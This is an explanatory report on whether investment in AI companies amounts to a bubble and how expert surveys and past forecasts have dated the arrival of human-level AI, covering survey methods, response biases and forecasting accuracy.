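Goldfarb and Kirsch examined 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970 to learn why some set off bubbles and others didn't, then tested their conclusions on 30 more recent ones. They found four conditions that make a bubble more likely. In their view, a bubble can't form unless profits are uncertain and people can buy shares closely tied to the technology, but all four conditions together don't guarantee one.

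One condition is uncertainty about who will profit. Early radio was obviously useful, but nobody knew whether the money would come from broadcasting, selling radio sets or making transmitters, so investors could make a case for each. With the telephone, it was clear which company would benefit once the US Supreme Court upheld Alexander Graham Bell's patents. AI is much more like radio, because the profits might go to chipmakers, data-centre owners, the builders of models or the businesses that use them. No patent protects the leaders, and Furman noted that a customer who finds Claude too expensive can easily switch to ChatGPT.

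Researchers still disagree about how capable AI will become, an uncertainty that the internet lacked. The New Yorker's *Is A.I. Actually a Bubble?* (2025) points out that the basic nature of the internet was settled by 2000, even though companies had not worked out how to make money from it.

Bubbles also need *pure plays*, companies that depend almost entirely on the new technology and whose shares people can buy. AI had few of these until 2026. Before then, investors could get a stake in Anthropic or OpenAI only by joining a private funding round or buying shares in a diversified company such as Amazon. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, went public in June 2026, and Anthropic followed in November. OpenAI may list its shares in 2027.

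Goldfarb and Kirsch's comparison of Cleveland and London suggests that a bubble is more likely when the public can buy shares. Charles Brush's electric arc lights were demonstrated in both cities around 1880. In Cleveland, a small circle of wealthy businesspeople financed Brush's company and mostly kept their shares, and no bubble formed. In London, anyone could buy shares in Brush's British affiliate, and traders had two weeks to pay. Prices soared in the spring of 1882 and then crashed. The American AI companies were financed in their early years much as Brush's company was in Cleveland, and are now moving to an arrangement like London's.

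A public market also makes shares easier to sell. Bernstein and Cummings note that early shareholders usually have to wait six months after an offering before selling, which for Anthropic would mean until about May 2027. They cite research that attributes part of the dot-com crash to the end of such waiting periods. Pessimists can also bet against a listed company, which tends to hold down its share price.

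AI easily meets the condition that investors share a compelling story. The story is that machines will soon do most of what people do at work, which would create a larger market than online shopping ever could. A single event often strengthens such stories. After Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927, 127 airline and aircraft companies sold shares to the public. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had a similar effect.

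The evidence that many novice investors have arrived is more mixed. In the dot-com years, customers of the online broker E*Trade were over seven times more likely to trade with borrowed money than those of the traditional firm Merrill Lynch. Krugman, who remembers bars showing financial news instead of sport in the late 1990s, sees no similar obsession now, and large established companies are paying for most of the construction. But this may be changing, as ECB staff expect American companies to raise about $212 billion by going public in 2026, up from $44 billion in 2025. They warn that big offerings can pass poorly understood risks to less informed buyers, including small savers.

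AI therefore meets three conditions clearly and the fourth in part, so a bubble is more likely than for a typical new technology. This doesn't settle the matter, partly because of how Goldfarb and Kirsch define a bubble. They count a boom and bust as one only if many novices invested and a shared story accompanied it, so two of their four conditions are partly true by definition. Their definition also requires prices to have fallen, so AI can't meet it while the boom lasts.

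### Do investors in exciting technologies always lose?

In *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, Haigh comes close to calling the investment in AI since 2022 a bubble. He writes that investors will surely be disappointed even if generative AI lives up to its promises, because history suggests that investors in the hottest areas "always are".

Haigh's two main examples, railways and Cisco, are sound. Railways transformed the United States in the later nineteenth century, but European investors paid for far more track than the country could profitably use. The banker J. P. Morgan then bought up struggling lines cheaply in the 1880s. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, briefly became the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Investors were right about the internet and its need for Cisco's products, but those who bought at the peak paid too much. When Haigh wrote his column in about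 2024, Cisco had higher sales and profits than in 2000 but was no longer among the fifty most valuable companies.

The history of the Nasdaq as a whole is a reason for caution too. After inflation, the index did not return to its March 2000 level until January 2018. Someone who bought it in March 2000, correctly expecting the internet to succeed, would have waited nearly eighteen years with no gain after inflation except dividends.

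But "always" is too strong. Furman's example of Tesla is one exception, and Amazon is another. Amazon's shares lost most of their value in the dot-com crash but later repaid even buyers at the peak many times over. Morgan made his fortune from railways, the technology that ruined the earlier investors. Investors' returns depended as much on timing and choice of company as on the technology.

Haigh's examples also come from booms that people remember because they ended badly. Goldfarb and Kirsch illustrate this problem with racehorses. If every Triple Crown winner ate a lot of oats, that proves nothing until someone checks what the losers ate. A fair test of Haigh's rule would also include exciting technologies whose investors did well or whose shares never crashed. Goldfarb and Kirsch's own sample includes important inventions without a boom and bust, such as the laser and polyester, though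 neither gave the public much of a story to invest in. But the Foreign Affairs article cites a 2018 study that found a large bubble around every one of the most radical inventions of the past two centuries.

Past booms can't be used to predict when a boom will end either. Christian Stolborg and Robin Greenwood studied American shares since 1980 that rose very steeply and then lost at least half their value within two years. Klement reports in *If people talk about a bubble, it's unlikely to crash soon* that about a quarter of them took more than a year after their peak to fall that far. Press discussion of a bubble in Yahoo was most intense about a year before the shares peaked and had faded by the time they collapsed. The study covers only shares that did collapse, so it can't show how often a steep rise ends that way. It does suggest that widespread talk of an AI bubble is a poor reason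 to expect a crash soon, and that a crash could still come after the talk fades.

### How human-level AI enters the price

The price of an AI company doesn't have to depend on the prospect of human-level AI. At a profit margin of 25 percent, Anthropic would need $280 billion of annual revenue to earn $70 billion. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports that the company's prospectus values the output of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year. The required revenue is about 0.7 percent of that output, and very good office software might earn that much without replacing anyone.

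Furman thinks many investors are paying for a more dramatic possibility, which he calls "small probabilities of infinity". As a made-up example, suppose there is a 5 percent chance that machines take over most knowledge work and Anthropic becomes worth $32 trillion, and a 95 percent chance that it is worth the $150 billion that New Constructs estimated. The average is 0.05 × $32 trillion + 0.95 × $0.15 trillion, or about $1.74 trillion, almost exactly the price after the first day of trading. That price would be fair by the economists' definition, even though investors would have a 95 percent chance of losing over 90 percent of their money.

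For Anthropic to be worth $32 trillion, human-level AI must arrive and the company must keep a large share of the profits, despite its rivals and any government that wants to tax or control them. The 5 percent is the chance of both, so it is not the market's forecast of human-level AI alone. It could reflect a 50 percent chance of human-level AI and a 10 percent chance of then keeping the profits, or the reverse. Investors with very different beliefs about the technology could therefore agree on the price.

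A crash in AI share prices would be ambiguous evidence about how near human-level AI is. If prices fell because new models stopped improving, or because businesses cancelled subscriptions to models that could not do the work, that would be a reason to expect human-level AI later. But prices could also fall because interest rates rose, or because competitors' models did the same work for a tenth of the price. In the last case, investors would lose money because capable AI had become plentiful. Usage would help to tell these cases apart, since growing numbers of people would use cheap, capable models even after the crash. The collapse of the expert-systems firms in the 1980s was better evidence about their technology, because customers were giving up the products too.

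A crash could also delay human-level AI without showing that the researchers were wrong. In *After the Bubble Bursts*, Krugman thinks a crash would almost certainly cause a recession and a slow recovery. OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to pay for the computing they have ordered, and experiments that need it would be delayed. Brush's lights met a similar delay. After the crash of 1882, Parliament, encouraged by the gas companies, passed a law that slowed the spread of electric lighting in Britain. Much of London stayed dark into the 1890s, long after Paris and New York had shown that the lights worked.

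## What dates have experts given for human-level AI when surveyed?

In most expert surveys since 2009, the year by which human-level AI is as likely as not to exist has fallen between 2040 and about 2060. But the same researchers give dates around 2100 or later when the question is about occupations instead of tasks, and in a small survey in October 2026, nearly half of respondents thought AGI already existed or was at most two years away. The date depends so much on who answers and how the question is worded that only a few of the changes between surveys show researchers responding to new evidence.

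### Early polls, 1972 to 2013

The oldest known survey is Donald Michie's, from 1972. He asked 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field how many years it would take to build a computing system "exhibiting intelligence at adult human level" (Michie 1973, *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*). According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent said 20 years or less, 32 percent said 20 to 50 years and 42 percent said more than 50. The median answer therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Michie presented the poll as a sample of subjective opinion, because nobody had an objective basis for a forecast.

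Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI forecasts, was struck by how cautious the respondents were at a time famous for absurd optimism. She pointed out in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015) that almost three quarters of their answers could still have been right 43 years later. Since 2022, only the 42 percent who said "more than 50 years" can still be right.

Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey of this kind until 2005. In 2006, people at AI@50, a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, answered an informal poll on when computers would be able to "simulate every aspect of human intelligence". According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* (2014), 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never". The number of participants is unknown, and many were probably students. Some may also have thought that "every aspect" included consciousness,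 and answered "never" because they doubted machines could be conscious, even if they expected machines to do all office work by 2030.

People at the 2009 AGI conference were far more optimistic. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* reports that Seth Baum and colleagues questioned 21 of them, most of whom did AI research. The median answers gave AI a 10 percent chance of passing the Turing test by 2020, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075. When respondents were asked to imagine an extra $100 billion of funding (or $1 billion in some copies, because of a typing error), their dates moved by only a few years. Respondents disagreed about whether a machine would first pass the Turing test, pass a test for eight-year-olds or do science worthy of a Nobel Prize.

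Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled a larger group in 2012 and 2013 about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents included people from a philosophy conference that Müller had organised, people from an AGI conference, and some of the most-cited authors in AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* reports their median answers as a 10 percent chance by 2022, 50 percent by 2040 and 90 percent by 2075.

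### The large surveys of AI authors

In 2016 Grace and colleagues sent a survey to everyone who had published in 2015 at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 authors they contacted responded, or 21 percent. Their main question was when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This is a much higher bar than Müller and Bostrom's, because the machines must beat people at everything and also cost less. Respondents overall gave a 50 percent chance of this happening by 2061.

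Grace and colleagues repeated the survey in 2022, with 738 respondents, and the even-odds date moved by one year, to 2060. For the 2023 round they added four more venues and offered each respondent $50. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, from 15 percent of the people reached, and an even-odds date of 2047.

AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026, but the researchers had answered in December 2024, before the models of 2025 and 2026 came out. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives a response rate of 10 percent, 1,580 analysed responses and an even-odds date of 2042.

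### The surveys of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, surveys the same people repeatedly. It began its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 with 339 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people from industry and policy research. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that they spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first surveys. The institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who have been unusually accurate in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

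The panel first gave dates for AGI in April and May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a system on sale that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

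The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If that happens, the median expert gave a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039, 50 percent by 2050, and 75 percent by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 percent chance of agreement before 2100, and under the same condition their 50 percent date was 2047.

The figure of 2050 leaves out the 20 percent chance that human-level AI doesn't arrive this century. Treating the median answers as one person's views gives an overall chance of 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 percent by 2050. The overall chance reaches 50 percent when the chance conditional on arrival this century reaches 0.5/0.8 = 62.5 percent. That is halfway between the conditional figures of 50 percent for 2050 and 75 percent for 2065, so the even-odds date is about 2057.

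The question's wording may push the forecast date even later. A forecaster who expects AGI in 2045, but thinks most panellists will not admit it until 2050, should answer 2050. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* had objected that an earlier question was about what panellists would say instead of what would happen, and the institute revised its report.

A newer survey gives much earlier dates. The online publication Cybernews questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, says that 22.3 percent thought AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent in three to five.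 In total, 66 percent thought AGI would exist by 2031. Only 3.9 percent thought it impossible. Even with a perfectly random sample of 103 people, the first figure could easily be off by eight percentage points, but that would not change the overall picture.

| Year of answers | Who answered | What had to arrive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 67 computer scientists | Adult human-level intelligence | 27% within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50, 42% later |
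| 2006 | Unknown number at AI@50 | Simulation of every aspect of human intelligence | 41% after more than 50 years, 41% never |
| 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Passing the Turing test | Even odds by 2040 |
| 2012–13 | 170 people from several groups | Most professions, as well as a typical person | Even odds by 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 AI authors | Every task, better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2061 |
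| 2022 | 738 AI authors | Same | Even odds by 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI authors | Same | Even odds by 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 AI authors | Same | Even odds by 2042 |
| April–May 2026 | Expert panel | Non-physical work, better than a 90th-percentile professional | 80% before 2100; if so, even odds by 2050 |
| October 2026 | 103 AI authors | A wide range of intellectual tasks, as well as a well-trained person | 22% already, 47% within two years, 66% within five |

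### Every task or every occupation

The dates in the table for 2016 to 2024 come from the question about tasks. In each round, Grace and colleagues asked other respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The dates for a 50% chance were about 2138 in the 2016 survey, 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. These are 56 to 104 years later than the dates for tasks.

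This makes little sense if respondents took the questions literally. A surgeon's job includes tasks such as examining patients, operating and deciding what to do when something goes wrong. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can do all of a surgeon's tasks, so full automation of occupations should arrive at about the same time or earlier.

The answers about a single occupation are just as odd, because respondents apparently thought AI was more likely to be able to do every task than to do one job. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* notes that the median respondent in 2023 gave a 5 percent chance that AI could do an AI researcher's job by 2033. Respondents asked about every task gave a median of 10 percent for the same ten years.

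Grace and colleagues say they do not know why the gap exists, but they suggest several possible reasons. Only the task question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the occupation question, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and to name a job that would be among the last to go. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may have pictured physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task". Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was about when adoption would be feasible.

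The assumption about science doesn't seem to explain most of the difference, since respondents would have to think it quite likely that a disaster will halt research for decades. The other explanations are more plausible, and they suggest that the later dates partly reflect expectations about robots and employers, which matter less to a forecast of machines that can do people's *intellectual* work.

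The form of the question has a second, smaller effect. The survey asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a given probability, such as 50 percent, and asked the other half how likely the outcome was within a given number of years, such as 20. In 2023 the first group's answers put a 50 percent chance of AI being able to do every task 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which form is more accurate, so they give the two equal weight. The published date of 2047 therefore combines estimates of about 2040 and 2057.

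Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, checked 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for tasks or occupations, and six of those gave only the date for tasks. Adamczewski prefers to combine the answers to the two questions, which gives a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103. A combined forecast keeps writers from picking whichever date suits their argument. But if respondents thought the two questions were about different events, 2073 is an average across both and may not match what anyone expects for either.

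### Who answers

People who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to work on it, attend conferences about it and answer surveys on it. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, raised this problem with Müller and Bostrom's poll. The AGI conference supplied 72 of the poll's 170 respondents, or 42 percent, and its attendees were the group most willing to answer. Only 29 respondents, or 17 percent, were among the 100 most-cited authors in AI. The median date for a 50 percent chance of human-level AI was 2040 for the AGI group and 2050 for the most-cited authors. Because both groups answered the same question, this ten-year gap measures the difference between AGI researchers and the wider field better than any comparison between surveys.

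Oren Etzioni, another critic of the poll, wrote to 193 fellows of the main American AI society in 2016. According to *Timeline of AI timelines*, 80 replied. None expected superintelligence within 10 years, 7.5 percent expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent in more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. This is weaker evidence against the earlier dates than it appears, because superintelligence is a higher bar than human-level AI, and someone who expected it in 2045 would have given the same answer, "more than 25 years", as someone who expected it in 2500.

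Inviting everyone who published at large conferences avoids the bias towards AGI enthusiasts, but it probably underrepresents people who have used the most capable unreleased models, because the leading AI companies now publish less at these venues. These people know more about recent progress, but they also have money and reputations at stake in it.

Between 79 and 90 percent of the authors invited to the 2016, 2023 and 2024 rounds did not answer. In the journal version of the 2023 paper, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. The invitations described the subject vaguely, so people who cared about AGI had little reason to respond more often than others. This was a good precaution, but neither it nor the similar response rates can show what the people who did not answer believe.

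The overall date also depends on where respondents studied. In 2023, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a date 11 years earlier than everyone else did. If their share of the sample rose by 20 percentage points, the overall date would move about two years earlier without anyone changing their mind.

### Which changes reflect new evidence?

The dates in the 2016 survey were about 20 years later than those in Müller and Bostrom's poll. Deep learning had its first great successes between the two, so the evidence probably didn't make researchers more pessimistic. The 2016 survey's higher bar for human-level AI and smaller share of AGI researchers explain the later dates much better.

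The definition may matter less than the sample, though. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which machine-learning researchers estimated when AI would do more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. This is a lower bar than Grace's, but the even-odds date was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Respondents may have a general idea of human-level AI in mind and pay little attention to the details of the definition.

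The 13-year shift toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 is the strongest sign that experts' forecasts responded to evidence. The question stayed the same, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. Grace and colleagues had added four venues, but authors from the original two held very similar views to the full sample. Even the question form that produced later dates gave a wait of 34 years in 2023, shorter than the 2022 wait for both forms combined.

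But the same respondents changed their forecasts for specific tasks much less. Of the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, forecasts for 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average change was one year. If researchers had based the general date on these forecasts, it should not have moved by 13 years. ChatGPT seems to have changed their overall impression of how fast AI was advancing more than their view of what remained to be done.

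The further move to 2042 in the 2024 round probably also reflects new evidence, since the question and the six venues were the same. But the change is smaller, and it is less certain because the response rate fell from 15 to 10 percent.

The expert panel's date of 2050 does not show that opinion turned more cautious in 2026, because the panel includes economists and policy researchers and answered a different question. Repeated answers from the same people are better evidence, since, as *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* points out, an average can move just because different people are forecasting. The institute has no earlier AGI dates from this panel, but it asked twice about AI's likely impact by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the expected impact rose somewhat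 over nine months, from an average of 7.86 to 8.06 for the experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the superforecasters.

Some of the jump to the October 2026 figures may well be a response to the models released that year, but nobody can say how much, because Cybernews also set a lower bar, used a much smaller sample, and did not require machines to be cheaper than people. The 22.3 percent who think AGI already exists disagree with their colleagues about what counts as AGI or what current models can do, rather than about future progress.

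### What a median date hides

Suppose three experts put the chance of human-level AI by 2047 at 90, 50 and 10 percent. The average is 50 percent, so a survey reports 2047 as the even-odds date. It would report the same date if all three had said 50 percent. The date therefore doesn't show whether the experts agree that nobody knows or disagree so sharply that at least one of them has badly misjudged the situation.

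The real surveys contain both kinds of uncertainty. In 2023, respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10 percent chance of machines doing every task, 20 years for 50 percent and 50 years for 90 percent. A typical respondent's range, from the 10 percent date to the 90 percent date, therefore ran from 2028 to 2073. Respondents also differed from one another by about as much. The middle 70 percent of them put the 50 percent date between 7 and 50 years away.

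Adamczewski found one large group of experts who thought it almost certain that all occupations would be automated by 2100 and another who thought it almost impossible, so a date in the middle reflects neither view. A simple average of the years would be even more misleading, because Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years. A few such answers raise the average wait for a 50% chance of automating every occupation to about 784,000 years.

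A single date also encourages people to treat the years before it as safe. By the expert panel's figures, the overall chance of AGI by 2039 is 0.8 × 0.25 = 20 percent. A government that read only the headline and prepared for 2050 would have a one-in-five chance of being at least eleven years late.

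## Do past forecasting failures count against present forecasts?

Past failures are a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a confident date for human-level AI, but they are weak evidence that it is far away. The main study of old forecasts contained a mistake that undermines one of its findings. Among more recent forecasts, surveys and tournaments have mostly underestimated AI's progress, while company leaders have given dates that were too early.

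### Is human-level AI always twenty years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always about twenty years away. Such a forecast makes current work sound important, and the forecaster will probably have changed jobs or retired before anyone can check it. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, checked the joke against 95 predictions made since 1950, reducing each to a single year. About 36 percent put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead.

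They found much less support for a rival theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* shows almost no correlation between forecasters' ages and how long they expect to wait for AI.

Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, and that both looked like the 15 predictions that had already failed. They inferred that recent predictions might well contain the same errors. But a prediction could have failed by 2012 only if its date had passed. A 1965 prediction that AI would arrive in 2060 could not have been in the failed group, however bad the reasoning behind it. That group was bound to consist mostly of predictions that AI would arrive within a short time, so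 its resemblance to the other predictions is weak evidence of a shared error.

Armstrong and Sotala apparently misread a spreadsheet column when they compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they appear to have used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", so an expert who gave reasons could count as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted experts could count as an expert. Goertzel and Hutter were counted as non-experts, and Darrach, the Life reporter, as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Brooks appeared in both groups.

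Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by who had made them. The table combines those results with median dates from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Who made the predictions | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
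| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2031 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 2101 |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% | 2042 |

The joke fits AGI researchers and futurists much better than other AI researchers. If the other researchers' predictions of up to 75 years had been spread evenly, about 15 percent of all their predictions would have fallen 10 to 25 years ahead. The actual figure was 27 percent, which is a mild cluster compared with the 54 percent among AGI researchers and futurists. It is too early to tell whether the later dates were more accurate, because none of the median predicted dates has arrived.

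The pattern also depends on whose predictions the collectors happened to find. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts by individuals in a later version of the collection came from three groups. The earliest AI scientists made 5, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s made 18, and people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 made 23. Futurists who read one another's posts can easily settle on similar dates, so 18 forecasts from one circle are much weaker evidence than 18 independent ones.

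Published predictions of human-level AI are probably biased toward early dates, because optimists are more likely to enter the field and more likely to announce a date. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that drawing forecasters from an optimistic group makes predictions about two decades earlier, and that relying on volunteered predictions rather than survey answers makes them less than a decade earlier.

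### Forecasts that underestimated AI

Forecasts of smaller steps can be checked sooner than forecasts of human-level AI, so they provide earlier evidence of forecasters' accuracy. In their 2016 survey of AI researchers, Grace and colleagues also asked when machines would be able to do 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or transcribing speech. Levermore (2023) calculated that the answers implied machines would be able to do about nine of the tasks by February 2023, and judged that they could do ten.

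Levermore also gave the forecasts a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. The AI authors scored 0.21, which is respectable but not impressive. Multiplying all their predicted waits by 1.5 would have worsened the score, and so would dividing them by 1.5. By 2023, therefore, the forecasts showed no general bias toward dates that were too early or too late, although text and code had improved faster than the authors expected, and game-playing and robotics more slowly.

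Their forecasts for mathematics look much worse now than they did in 2023. The 2016 respondents thought it would take 35 years for AI to have an even chance of winning the Putnam, an American contest for undergraduates, and 50 years for it to produce theorems of the highest standard. In December 2024, the median respondent in the same series of surveys expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow.

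That comparison comes from *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a review of 18 months of forecasts. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that experts did better but were still too slow, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Even Todd, whose own forecasts were among the bolder ones, predicted a score of only 32 percent for the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with known answers. Models reached 94 percent by September.

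Todd blames two mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, but Todd's forecasts assumed a pace between the old one and the new one. Todd also misjudged how scores rise. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 percent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20, because both are doublings. If scores keep doubling, a forecaster who expects the same two-point gain every year will fall further behind each time.

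Tournaments with more formal rules have had similar results. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, scored forecasts on 69 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but they were too low for benchmarks (the standard tests of AI systems) and too high for computing power and the number of research papers. They were only slightly more accurate than a forecast that treated every value in the permitted range as equally likely. Prieto doubts the computing questions were very relevant, since many concerned supercomputers that do little AI work.

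The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts that 169 superforecasters and specialists made in a 2022 tournament. An AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance and the specialists 8.6 percent. But the forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become cheaper than it did, and machines that capture carbon from the air to spread faster than they did.

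Superforecasters have also underestimated AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that the median superforecaster expected AI to overtake their benchmark for forecasting accuracy by 2028, while the median expert said 2030 and the public 2033. AI had already matched superforecasters by July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

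Benchmarks can overstate progress, because developers aim for high scores and a high score doesn't show that a system can do a day's work. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment or economic output so far. Some benchmark forecasts were too high. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that 421 people surveyed around the end of 2024 expected AI to fix 88 percent of the software faults in a well-known benchmark by the end of 2025. The best system fixed 81 percent. On FrontierMath, however, AI had already passed the median forecast for the end of 2025 before that year began, according to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*.

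*AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI becomes superintelligent within three years, predicted progress that was too fast, but not by much. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimate in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that AI progressed at about 65 percent of the predicted pace in 2025. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the estimate to about 75 percent. On these measures, the scenario was closer than forecasts that assumed a return to slower progress, even though many readers would have dismissed it as hype.

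### Dated claims about AGI since 2022

Few of the dates people have given for AGI since 2022 have passed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists three predictions by AI company leaders that came due in 2025 and grades all three as missed. The scorecard is anonymous and uses two language models to check its verdicts.

Only Elon Musk's forecast was about human-level AI or something beyond it. He predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. It is hard to dispute that this forecast failed, since even in October 2026 only 22 percent of the AI authors in the Cybernews survey thought that AGI existed, and their definition of AGI was much less demanding than his prediction.

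The other two predictions are less clear failures. OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Lifland and Kokotajlo note that by September of that year Anthropic's coding agent was earning more than $500 million a year, so a lenient judge might say that some agents had. Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90 percent of code by 2025. It did not, but AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, so he seems to have been off by a year or two rather than a generation.

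A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that in 2023 Amodei predicted something that sounded a lot like AGI within two or three years, a period that ended in 2026. The paraphrase is too vague to show whether he was right, because AI systems can now converse like an educated person but can't replace one in every desk job.

Company leaders have an incentive to predict early dates, because these attract investors and recruits. Todd suggests correcting for this by assuming that whatever they expect in six months will take between six and 18. This would have worked well for the past 18 months, but it is a poor guide to claims about events ten years away. Ignoring bold claims altogether would also have been a mistake. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, with being one of the few people to foresee the advances in mathematics, a forecast the AI critic Gary Marcus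 had called "pure fantasy".

### The argument from past failure

Muehlhauser describes a common view that because AI has been overhyped repeatedly, today's forecasts are probably too optimistic as well. This argument depends on several premises, some much better supported by the evidence than others.

The record of failed forecasts of human-level AI is shorter than people assume when they cite it against present forecasts. The founders' forecasts failed, and so did some from the small AGI movement of the 2000s, but hardly anyone in the 1980s gave a date for human-level AI. Many other old forecasts cannot be scored. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for lessons in predictions made at least ten years ahead and found very few, because forecasters had seldom given probabilities and often used vague wording. One forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation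 would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", and it is unclear whether a chess computer, or anything else built by 2000, would count.

The record is also one-sided because, until human-level AI exists, forecasts of when it will arrive can be proved too early but not too late. Even if half of all forecasters were too optimistic and half too pessimistic, the list of failures in 2026 would contain only optimists. The scored forecasts about benchmarks don't have this problem, because many of those events have happened, and the errors go both ways.

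The critics have a stronger argument when they say that today's forecasters face the same difficulties as earlier ones. Armstrong and Sotala draw on research that found experts judge better when the task repeats, feedback comes quickly and the problem divides into parts. Human-level AI will arrive only once, and an expert who gives a date for it may wait decades to learn whether it was right.

They also distinguish hard work from new insight. Managers can estimate how long a large but familiar job will take, but nobody can estimate when someone will have a missing idea. Their example was that mathematicians had no good way to predict when someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. A forecaster who relies on a steady trend, such as faster chips, therefore has to show that no new idea is needed, and many have not done so.

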